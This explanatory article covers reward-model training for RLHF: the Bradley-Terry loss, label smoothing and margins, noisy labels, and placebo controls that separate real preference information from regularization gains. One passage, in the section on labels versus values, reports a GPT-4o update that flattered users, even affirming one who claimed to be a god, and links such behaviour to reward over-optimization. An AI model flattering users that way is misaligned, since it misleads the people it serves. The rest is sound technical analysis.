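# Separating preference information from regularization in reward model gains

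## Reward models, regularization and the question of where a gain comes from

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a single numerical score to a prompt and response, and is trained so that its scores agree with recorded preferences. Developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several outputs from it. Reward models are a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT.

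Because a reward model's scores stand in for human judgment, researchers try to make them more accurate. They change the loss function, clean the labels, or record something in addition to the choice itself, such as how sure the annotator was or how long the decision took. When accuracy then rises, the reward model may have captured more of what people prefer, or the addition may have regularized training by constraining the fitted model, just as meaningless data would have. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the extra data, but the accuracy gain alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

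### From comparisons to scores

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better"; an eight-point scale that Anthropic used in its early work has no tie. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most developers discard the grades and keep only which response was preferred. According to the same book, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a comparison by an AI judge costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy.

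Developers turn choices into scores using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(d), where d, the reward gap, is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

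Suppose the annotator chose A, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.4. The reward gap d is 1.0, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B, the gap would be −1.0 and the loss 1.31. Each training step moves the parameters to widen the gap, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. This strength never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers the loss on that pair a little more. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither the gap nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

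Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out the formula's assumptions about people: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution of the same width for every pair. They also point out how sparse the data are. In the public Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modeling, a given response usually appears in only one. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to infer scores from features of the text that recur across thousands of pairs. Relying on shared features makes reward models useful on new text, but it also lets an error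 on one pair spread to others.

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, uses this test across domains such as chat and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Five of them compare one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, and the sixth, on questions with several right answers, has its own scoring rule. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a reward gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10.

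### Three uses of the scores

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, β times a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. The policy then maximizes the average of

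r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the frozen starting model. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

Best-of-n requires no further training: the policy draws n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. As Sun and colleagues stress, only the order of the scores matters for picking outputs. Reinforcement learning also depends on their size. If a change to the reward model halves every score, best-of-n selects the same responses, but reinforcement learning optimizes a reward half as large against the same KL penalty, which is equivalent to doubling β.

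Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from a mathematical fact about the objective above: the policy that maximizes it gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) depends on the prompt alone and so cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The policy's own log-probabilities thus act as an implicit reward. Developers put the difference between two such log-ratios, times β, in place of d in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on it directly. With β = 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6 has an implicit reward gap of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and a loss of 0.31 as in the example above. Almost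 everything that holds for the fitting of a reward model therefore has a counterpart in DPO. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note one shared limit, that the standard loss uses the direction of a preference but not its strength.

### Overfitting, noise and regularization

A network with billions of parameters can fit its training labels far better than it predicts new ones. This is overfitting, and reward models are prone to it. Lambert describes a case from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs through the dataset, the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch and averaging their losses. The labels stayed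 the same, so the fix added no information about what annotators preferred.

That is regularization in the sense that matters here: any change to training that constrains the fitted model without supplying information about which response in a particular pair is better. Early stopping ends training before the fit to the labels is complete. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Label smoothing trains the model as if every label had the same small probability of being wrong. An auxiliary loss gives the network a further task, for instance predicting the next word of the preferred response, so that it cannot devote itself entirely to fitting the comparisons. (The KL penalty is a regularizer too, but it constrains the policy and leaves the reward model as it is.)

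In practice, researchers regularize reward models less than these options suggest. They commonly train for a single pass through the data, and according to Lambert, most reward models have no regularization beyond the loss itself. Even the single pass may not be the best setting, since eight of the eighteen best models that Malik and colleagues trained and listed had gone through the data twice. So researchers often compare a new idea with a baseline that nobody has regularized carefully, and almost any added regularization could help.

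Noise in the labels makes that room larger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. If seven in ten annotators would prefer response A to response B, the matching reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the dataset holds only one label for the pair, and if that label is A, the loss on it keeps falling as the gap grows to 3 and beyond. Averaged over all the annotators who might have answered, a gap of 3 in A's favor has a loss of 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores the two responses equally. Three times in ten, the recorded label is B, and training pushes the gap the wrong way. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats predicted probabilities that approach 1 as a common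 failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a term to the training objective that limits the growth of the gap.

A Bradley-Terry model can imply more label noise than one might expect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from such a model with known rewards, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless choice. A perfect reward model would therefore agree with only about 66% of the labels, and a model that fit every label would be learning the errors too. The 33.6% figure depends on the rewards chosen for the simulation and is not an estimate for human annotators.

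Shrinking the score gap between two responses does not by itself change pairwise accuracy, because the same response still scores higher. Regularization raises accuracy through features shared across pairs. When a network fits a mistaken label too closely, it distorts features that also determine how it ranks other pairs, and it then ranks some of them incorrectly. With regularization limiting the fit, it may rank those pairs correctly.

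### A gain of two points

Suppose a team has a reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 70%. Its annotators also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3, and the team adds these ratings to the loss so that training more strongly encourages a wide reward gap on high-confidence pairs. Accuracy rises to 72%. Confidence ratings are an example of a side signal, which is data recorded in addition to the choice.

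The team will hope that the ratings carry information about the pairs, and there is good reason to think they could. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, though nobody compared the two. Ratings can also show which labels are most likely to be wrong. Checking whether real ratings carry this information doesn't require training a reward model on them. Khorasani and colleagues ran a separate audit of this kind, testing whether one annotator's strength rating predicts another annotator's held-out choice.

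It could equally be that any varied numbers would have produced the gain. Low ratings reduce the influence of some pairs, and if the baseline was overfitting its labels, reducing the influence of a random third of them might help as much. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an "implicit regularization effect" of strength signals, and they included runs with shuffled signals to check for it. Such a run works like a placebo arm, identical to the real one except that the signal attached to each pair carries no information about it.

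A new method also tends to get more effort than the baseline, with more learning rates tried, more training steps, and more random restarts from which to report the best. This could easily produce a two-point gain. The labels may also differ if the baseline uses older data. Annotators who have to state a confidence level may read both responses more carefully, in which case the gain would come from better choices rather than from the confidence ratings.

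Finally, the ratings may track a surface feature such as length. Longer responses tend to score higher, a bias that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the standard limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models. If annotators feel surest when one response is much longer than the other, training on their ratings makes the reward model weigh length more heavily, and accuracy rises on any test set whose labels share the bias. Length can also matter regardless of the annotators, because the implicit reward in DPO is a sum over the words of a response. Khorasani and colleagues proved that variation in length alone can produce differences in a quantity they fit to measure how uncertain the preferences on a prompt are. The placebo test can't rule out a length effect in the ratings, because the ratings do carry information about the pairs and shuffling them would remove the gain.

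These causes can also act together, and it is hard to tell afterwards which of them produced a gain. Meta added a margin based on preference strength to the reward model loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements after scaling. One would expect this if the margin acted as a regularizer, which matters less as data grow, or if it carried a real signal that enough ordinary comparisons eventually make redundant.

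### Agreement with labels and agreement with values

All of this concerns how well a reward model predicts recorded labels, which is a separate question from how well it captures what people value. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The labels reflect the annotator's instructions, the interface and the framing of the comparison, and they combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one choice. Preferences also change, sometimes during labeling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example of the gap between labels and values, in which a labeler rewards a confident but wrong answer.

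The distinction matters little while the reward model is only being tested, but it matters much more once a policy trains against the scores, because training then reinforces whatever raises them. Lambert separates two failures, overfitting and over-optimization. Overfitting lowers accuracy on new pairs from the same source, and regularizing the reward model can reduce it. Over-optimization occurs when the policy keeps improving on a score that was never quite the right target, and held-out pairs with the same biases don't reveal it. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that overweight supportiveness can reinforce such behavior, and a reward model that predicts those data more accurately would reward the flattery more reliably.

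The cause of a reward model's gain doesn't determine whether the gain improves the policy. Confidence ratings might add real information and outperform every placebo, yet still make the policy worse if they reflect only that annotators feel surest about answers that sound confident. A gain that came entirely from regularization might improve the policy if it removed errors the optimizer would have exploited.

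## What label smoothing and margins do to a reward model

Label smoothing assumes the same error probability, ε, for every label. A margin sets the minimum amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Researchers often set ε or the margin separately for each pair, using a side signal such as annotator confidence. A little algebra shows how each changes the loss, and which part of a pair-by-pair method could carry information about preferences.

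### The smoothed loss

With ε = 0.1, the reward model receives 90% of the loss for the recorded choice and 10% of the loss it would have had if the annotator had chosen the other response. Reversing the choice turns the reward gap d into −d, so the smoothed loss is

(1 − ε)(−log σ(d)) + ε(−log σ(−d)).

It follows from the definition of σ that σ(−d) = e^(−d) σ(d). Taking logarithms gives −log σ(−d) = −log σ(d) + d, and putting this into the second term gives

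(1 − ε)(−log σ(d)) + ε(−log σ(d) + d) = −log σ(d) + εd.

Label smoothing is therefore the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty proportional to the reward gap. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a different kind of reward model, a language model that reads both responses and answers "A" or "B". The difference between that model's raw scores for the two letters replaces d.

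The ordinary loss widens the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(d), and smoothing subtracts ε from that strength. At a gap of 1 the push falls from 0.27 to 0.17. At a gap of 3 it falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so training now narrows the gap. The two forces balance where σ(d) = 1 − ε, which means

d = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With label smoothing, the loss on a single pair is lowest at a reward gap of 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. No finite gap minimizes the ordinary loss on a single pair.

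The penalty applies to the signed gap d, which is negative when the reward model ranks a pair wrongly. For these pairs, smoothing slightly weakens the correction, from 0.95 to 0.85 at a gap of −3. The relative reduction is small for badly misranked pairs and largest for pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence.

### Random flips and how to undo them

Label smoothing is equivalent, on average, to adding random labeling errors. If we swap the two responses in each pair of a clean dataset with probability ε, regardless of their content, the expected Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is (1 − ε)(−log σ(d)) + ε(−log σ(−d)), which is the smoothed loss. The equivalence holds only on average because a large network that trains repeatedly on one fixed set of swaps can memorize them, whereas smoothing has no fixed errors to memorize. Since the swaps don't depend on the content of the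 responses, uniform smoothing adds no information about any particular pair.

Smoothing also does not remove errors already in the data. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, smoothing with ε = 0.1 trains the reward model as if 26% were wrong.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built a loss that does remove the average effect of random errors. They assume that each recorded label is the true one flipped with probability ε, which adds εd to the expected loss, as above. Now subtract c·d from the loss on every recorded label. For correct labels this lowers the loss by cd. For flipped labels the recorded gap is −d, so it raises the loss by cd. The average reduction is (1 − 2ε)cd, and this cancels the added εd when c = ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is

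−log σ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the extra term is −0.125d, so this correction rewards wide gaps. Smoothing penalizes them, although it makes the same assumption about random flips. Random flips make the recorded preferences look less decisive than the true ones, so recovering the true ones requires wider gaps.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for policies of a simple linear form, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels increases the bound on the estimation error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the corrected loss withstood label noise better than ordinary DPO or DPO with smoothing. However, ε is unknown for real data and has to be tuned. The corrected loss on a single pair also falls without limit as the gap grows, so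 a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately is even more prone to overfitting than it is with the uncorrected loss.

### When smoothing helps with noisy labels

Researchers studying ordinary classification had already encountered this conflict. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing counteracts label noise, partly by correcting labels and partly by shrinking the model's weights. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derived an optimal amount of smoothing for noisy labels, but left open whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes smoothing as mixing each label with an "uninformative and uniform" one, and notes that little theory explained why this should help, beyond the idea of being "conservative".

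Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, found that the advantage of smoothing disappears when noise is high. They allowed the amount of smoothing to be negative, which sets the target for the recorded choice above 1, for instance at 1.1, with −0.1 for the alternative. Suppose that ε* is the amount of smoothing that would work best on clean labels, and that a share e of the labels is flipped at random. For two classes, their theorem gives the best amount of smoothing on the noisy labels as

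ε = (ε* − e)/(1 − 2e).

Label noise already smooths the labels somewhat, so less smoothing needs to be added. If ε* is 0.1, the best amount to add is 0.056 when 5% of labels are wrong, zero when 10% are, and −0.17 when 20% are. If clean labels need no smoothing (ε* = 0), the formula gives −e/(1 − 2e), which is the correction in robust DPO.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement on preference labels of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. If every pair had a right answer and each labeler missed it at random with probability e, two labelers would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73% would then imply an error rate e of about 0.16, and 63% about 0.25. At these error rates, the theorem would support positive smoothing only if clean labels called for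 an ε above 0.16.

Real disagreement is less uniform than that, because it concentrates on pairs of similar quality. The theorem also averages over all possible label flips, so it leaves out the harm from a network memorizing the particular wrong labels in its dataset. Smoothing may well reduce that harm, which could reconcile Lukasik and colleagues' result with the later one. But this would be protection against overfitting, so where positive smoothing improves a reward model, regularization is a better explanation than the recovery of true preferences from noisy ones.

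### Constant margins

A constant margin m changes the loss to −log σ(d − m), which is the ordinary loss with the gap d reduced by m. With m = 1, a pair with a gap of 1 gets the gradient that a tied pair would get without the margin, so the gradient's magnitude with respect to d is 0.50 instead of 0.27. A constant margin therefore enlarges gaps, unlike smoothing, which shrinks them.

The table compares the four losses, with ε = 0.1 and m = 1. A positive push widens the gap. The last column gives the gap that minimizes the loss averaged over all annotators for the earlier pair, on which seven in ten would choose response A.

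| Loss | Push at d = −1 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 3 | Best gap, single label | Best gap, 7 in 10 choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: −log σ(d) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 | no finite value | 0.85 |
| Smoothed: −log σ(d) + εd | 0.63 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Noise-corrected: −log σ(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε) | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.17 | no finite value | 1.10 |
| Constant margin: −log σ(d − m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | no finite value | 1.43 |

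All four losses train the reward model to score A higher in this pair. They differ in how far apart the scores should be, and therefore in how much each kind of pair affects training. A very large margin brings the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference close to 1 for every pair, whether or not the reward model already ranks it correctly.

A constant margin, like uniform label smoothing, adds no information about any particular pair. It counts as regularization in the sense used here even though it makes scores larger, so regularization doesn't have to make a reward model more cautious. Comparing a team's margins with label smoothing can't show whether the margins carry information, because the two change training in opposite directions.

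### Average level and variation across pairs

Return to the team whose annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Suppose that it turns the ratings into soft labels, with ε = 0.02 for the most confident choices, 0.10 for the middle ones and 0.18 for the least confident. If the three ratings are equally common, the average, ε̄, is 0.10. The loss on pair i is −log σ(d_i) + ε_i d_i, and its sum over the dataset splits exactly into three parts:

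Σ −log σ(d_i) + ε̄ Σ d_i + Σ (ε_i − ε̄) d_i.

The middle part is uniform smoothing at 0.10, which requires no ratings. The last part equals the number of pairs times the covariance between ε_i and d_i. Minimizing it widens gaps where confidence is high and narrows them where confidence is low, and any information the ratings carry about particular pairs has to enter through this part. If the team compares its method with an unsmoothed baseline, it also credits the ratings with the effect of the middle part. Using a baseline with every ε set to 0.10 avoids this.

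The same formula covers cruder changes to labels. A hard label has ε_i = 0. Setting ε_i to 0.5 makes the loss lowest when the two responses tie, and setting it to 1 flips the label, since the loss becomes −log σ(d_i) + d_i = −log σ(−d_i). Flipping a selected 20% of hard labels therefore raises the average ε to 0.20 and also makes ε vary across pairs. Soft labels from a teacher model, as in knowledge distillation, also have both an average ε and variation across pairs.

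The variation may carry no information. If the ratings reflected only how tired the annotator was, the last part of the sum would increase some gaps and decrease others for reasons unrelated to preference. With soft labels, these effects cancel on average because the loss is linear in ε_i.

Variation in the margin from pair to pair doesn't average out, because the loss is not linear in the margin. Suppose each pair randomly gets a margin of 0 or 2. At a gap of 3, the average push is 0.16, compared with 0.12 under a constant margin of 1. At a gap of −1, it is 0.84, compared with 0.88. Random margins therefore push slightly less on misranked pairs and slightly more on pairs that are already well separated. A constant margin misses this effect, so a fair test of a margin signal should compare it with random margins that have the same average and spread.

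### Measured gains from uniform smoothing

Wang and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests. Their reward model, GRAM, first learned to write pairs of responses to a prompt without seeing which was better, and then learned from labels to choose between responses. Both stages used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. With a base model of 3 billion parameters, GRAM without smoothing scored 68.4% on held-out pairs from the same collection and 82.1% on RewardBench. "Vanilla" smoothing raised these scores to 69.1% and 82.5%, and the team's own version raised them to 70.6% and 83.6%. Vanilla smoothing probably spreads ε over the whole vocabulary, as is usual in a language model, while the team's version moves it only between the letters "A" and "B".

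The gains from the vanilla version are small. The held-out set has 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. For comparison, leaving out the first training stage lowered GRAM's RewardBench score by 3.9 points. When the reward models were used to train policies, smoothing a generative reward model without the first stage raised the policy's win rate from 6.8% to 8.8%, as judged by GPT-4.

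They also varied ε in a model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection peaked at 71.9% near ε = 0.01, while accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1% at ε = 0.1. Both declined beyond 0.1. The best ε was about ten times larger for RewardBench, which resembles the training data less. This is typical of a regularizer, since a tighter constraint tends to help more when the test data is further from the training data. The researchers chose 0.1 using these same test results, so the reported gain is probably somewhat optimistic.

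In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in a reward model for generated music. They trained it on about 110,000 pairs labeled by an AI model, Qwen3-Omni, and then fine-tuned it on human comparisons. Without label smoothing, the model was badly overconfident after the first stage. Its average loss on human-labeled pairs could exceed 1.2, whereas giving both options equal probability would produce a loss of 0.69. Its accuracy was much less affected.

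Smoothing the first-stage labels with ε = 0.1 (0.2 in the paper's notation, which splits the smoothing between the two options) raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on how well the music followed the instructions. A model trained only on the human comparisons reached 75.0% and 69.3%. Most of the benefit of the AI-labeled data therefore appeared only with label smoothing.

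Random labeling errors can't account for much of this. Qwen3-Omni gave the same answer about 94% of the time when asked twice about the same pairs, and the researchers had already discarded pairs where its answer depended on presentation order. Its mistakes were mostly consistent. Smoothing doesn't identify these mistakes, but it may have kept the reward model from fitting the AI judge's judgments so tightly that the human labels could no longer change what it had learned.

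The gain can't be credited to smoothing alone, because the smoothed run also had a shorter first stage. It stopped after one and a half passes through the data, while the unsmoothed run continued for about 14,000 steps until it converged. But early stopping is also regularization, so the confound makes little difference to whether the gain came from preference information. The small test set is a bigger worry, since on 500 pairs the two gains amount to 13 and 15 more correct answers.

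Ma and colleagues also replaced some of the labels with those of a second AI judge, Gemini, a change that adds information, unlike smoothing. Averaged over the two kinds of judgment, smoothing alone reached 75.6%, the mixed labels without smoothing reached 76.8%, and both together reached 77.5%. On another music dataset, the combination matched the ratings less well than either change alone, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.53 for smoothing and 0.55 for the mixed labels.

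### Smoothing that made reward models worse

Other experiments found performance drops. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, compared several versions of the Bradley-Terry loss after an extensive search over learning rates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, list an earlier paper's results for two dataset sizes. All models in the table trained on Unified-Feedback, and the figures are average accuracies on RewardBench.

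| Source | Reward model | Training pairs | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GRAM, 3B, vanilla smoothing | 400,000 | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Generative, 8B | 400,000 | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scoring model, Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 70.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scoring model, Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.2% | 61.1% |
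| Xie and colleagues | Scoring model, Gemma 2B | 80,000 | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Scoring model, Llama 3B | 80,000 | 75.2% | 74.4% |

In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, smoothing raised average accuracy with 400,000 pairs and lowered it with 40,000. One would expect the reverse if smoothing worked simply by limiting overfitting, because it would then help most when data are scarce. A single category dominates each change. With the larger dataset, accuracy on reasoning rose by 12 points while the other three categories fell slightly. With the smaller one, accuracy on safety fell by 12 points. Swings that large in one category suggest that the averages depend on some quirk of the training run or the benchmark as much as on smoothing.

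The unsmoothed Gemma model from Xie and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs and scored 72.3%, higher than the smoothed Gemma model trained on five times as much data. Careful tuning is a plausible reason, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. If so, tuning helped more here than smoothing did. Other constraints also did little to improve that tuned baseline. Gradient clipping, layer normalization and a batch-level penalty on the size of rewards each changed the average by less than half a point, and adding a margin based on ratings lowered it by one point.

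Xie and colleagues argue that smoothing does harm because it weakens training updates that are already too small when two responses are similar. The update from a pair depends on the prediction error, 1 − σ(d), multiplied by the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Two pieces of code that differ by one bug have similar representations, so they produce a weak update even when the reward model ranks them wrongly.

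The algebra only partly supports this explanation. At ε = 0.1, a pair with a gap of zero keeps 80% of its update, while a pair with a gap of 2 keeps about 16%, so smoothing shifts relative weight toward pairs that the model finds hard to separate. The results by category are also mixed. Accuracy on reasoning, where close pairs are common, fell from 75.4% to 72.3% with Gemma but rose from 71.7% to 72.5% with Llama. When the researchers rescaled each pair's loss to offset the distance effect, smoothing lowered the Gemma model's score by only 0.1 points instead of 2.3. Whatever the mechanism, the effect of smoothing evidently depends on the rest of the training setup.

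### Smoothing selected pairs

*Secrets of RLHF* (January 2024) uses a method that both regularizes and adds information. It trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different orders and used their average reward gap on each pair to measure preference strength. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models tended to disagree with the labels they had trained on for those pairs.

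The strength measure carries information about particular pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength, 54% of pairs near zero strength, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength. This information required no new annotation, because the ten models had learned from the rest of the dataset which labels looked out of place.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues then combined label smoothing with margins. Their introduction describes smoothing ambiguous pairs, but their list of methods applies it to pairs with a strength below zero. Every pair also received a margin equal to its strength. The paper prints the margin outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training, so they presumably used −log σ(d − m). On the original validation labels, the ordinary reward model and one with margins alone scored higher than the models with corrected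 labels, but their scores peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. The corrected models were more stable when GPT-4 supplied the validation labels. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, they also kept the policy from drifting abruptly from its starting model.

One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of regularization. They trained reward models only on the tenth of the data with the highest preference strength, where few labels should be wrong. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero as the model picked up surface patterns. Soft labels prevented this and improved accuracy substantially. With so few wrong labels to correct, the benefit must have come mainly from limiting how closely the model fit the training data.

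The full method does not separate the two effects. For instance, smoothing a quarter of the pairs by 0.1 raises the average ε to 0.025, but it also singles out the pairs whose labels are most suspect. The margins likewise raise the average gap that training requires and vary it from pair to pair. To measure how much the selection contributed, the researchers would have had to smooth the same number of randomly chosen pairs and reassign the same margins to different pairs.

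## How permuted and placebo signals separate the two effects

Reassigning the same margins to different pairs creates a permuted arm. The reward model trains on exactly the same numbers as in the real method, with the same average and spread, but a pair's number no longer has anything to do with that pair. A permuted arm is one kind of placebo arm. With a baseline that has no side signal at all, researchers can split the improvement into two parts:

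total gain = signal gain + placebo gain.

The signal gain is the real arm's result minus the placebo arm's, and the placebo gain is the placebo arm's result minus the baseline's.

### Reading the two parts

In an invented example, a team collects confidence ratings, and its reward model's accuracy is 70% at baseline, 72% with shuffled ratings and 73% with the real ones. The total gain is 3 points, of which 2 are the placebo gain and 1 is the signal gain. The team could have gotten two thirds of the improvement with made-up ratings instead of the annotators' ratings.

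If the arm with shuffled ratings instead scores 69% and the other two scores stay the same, the placebo gain is −1 point and the signal gain is 4 points, more than the total gain. Misplaced ratings can do harm because a high rating that lands on a mislabeled pair makes training widen a gap in the wrong direction. The signal gain measures the effect of keeping each rating with its own pair. It overstates the benefit of collecting ratings, which is still 3 points. A placebo comparison therefore also needs a baseline, because real ratings could beat shuffled ones by 3 points without improving on the baseline, as would happen if the baseline and the real arm both scored 70% and the shuffled arm scored 67%.

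A placebo can lower accuracy in practice. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on about 43,000 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, then repeated the training without the pairs whose labels a small model predicted worse with the text than without it. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72.74% to 73.53%. The placebo, removing the same number of pairs at random, lowered it to 71.40%. The total gain of 0.79 points is therefore the sum of a placebo gain of −1.34 and a signal gain of 2.13. Random removal mainly throws away data, and the filter had to make up for that loss before it could improve accuracy.

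*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The experiment gave some copies of a language model rewards that depended on their own actions, and gave matched copies uninformative rewards as a placebo. In later training, the copies that had controlled their rewards gained 3.24 points more than the placebo copies. The experiment also included reference copies that had done no reward learning, to test whether control had helped or its absence had hurt. The placebo copies gained 0.56 points more than the reference copies, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 1.50, so the placebo did no visible harm. But the placebo copies had also learned to avoid a penalty during their initial training, and a benefit from that could have hidden some harm.

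### A tuned baseline

Shuffled ratings are a haphazard regularizer, so their score isn't the best that regularization can achieve. In the first example, the team might reach 72.5% by tuning its baseline's label smoothing, weight decay and learning rate, which would take only some computing time. The real ratings would then add half a point to that score. Such a result is plausible because Xie and colleagues' tuned baseline performed strongly.

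The team should also add the real and the shuffled ratings to the tuned baseline. If the real ratings still help there but the shuffled ones don't, regularization is a poor explanation for the remaining gain. If the real ratings stop helping too, they may have mainly kept the reward model from fitting particular labels too closely, which good regularization does without them.

Most methods have a weight that controls how strongly the ratings affect the loss, and the team must choose its value for the placebo. Using the weight that worked best for the real ratings isolates the effect of how ratings are assigned to examples, but it may put the placebo at a disadvantage. Tuning the weight separately avoids this. The best weight for uninformative ratings may well be zero, which makes the placebo arm identical to the baseline, so a separately tuned placebo should rarely fall far below the baseline.

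### Six controls

Shuffling is one of several ways to remove information from a signal. Each removes something different, and so each tests a different null hypothesis.

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant equal to the mean | Average level of the signal | Spread, and every link with the pairs | Only the average level matters |
| Fresh random draws | Variation between pairs, roughly | Exact values and ties, and every link with the pairs | Any variation of this kind works as well |
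| Full permutation | The exact list of values | Every link with the pairs, including length, topic and annotator | It doesn't matter which pair gets which value |
| Permutation within strata | The list of values in each stratum, and so the signal's link with the strata | Links with the pairs inside a stratum | Within a stratum, it doesn't matter which pair gets which value |
| Same sampling, uninformative labels | Prompts, responses and the way of selecting them | The link between labels and quality | Seeing the texts explains the gain |
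| Compute-matched run without the signal | Training steps and tuning effort | The signal and its term in the loss | Extra training explains the gain |

The constant is the most useful comparison for soft labels, but margins also need a control that varies from pair to pair.

Fresh random scores seldom vary by the same amount as the real scores they replace. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) studies an extra reward for responses that agree with the majority answer to a prompt, and uses uniform random scores as a control. The paper notes that these scores differ from the real ones in their ties and spread. The spread matters because the training algorithm normalizes rewards within each group of responses. The paper proposes a closer control that would shuffle the real scores among the majority-agreeing responses to the same prompt. This would preserve each group's full set of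 values, and therefore its mean and standard deviation.

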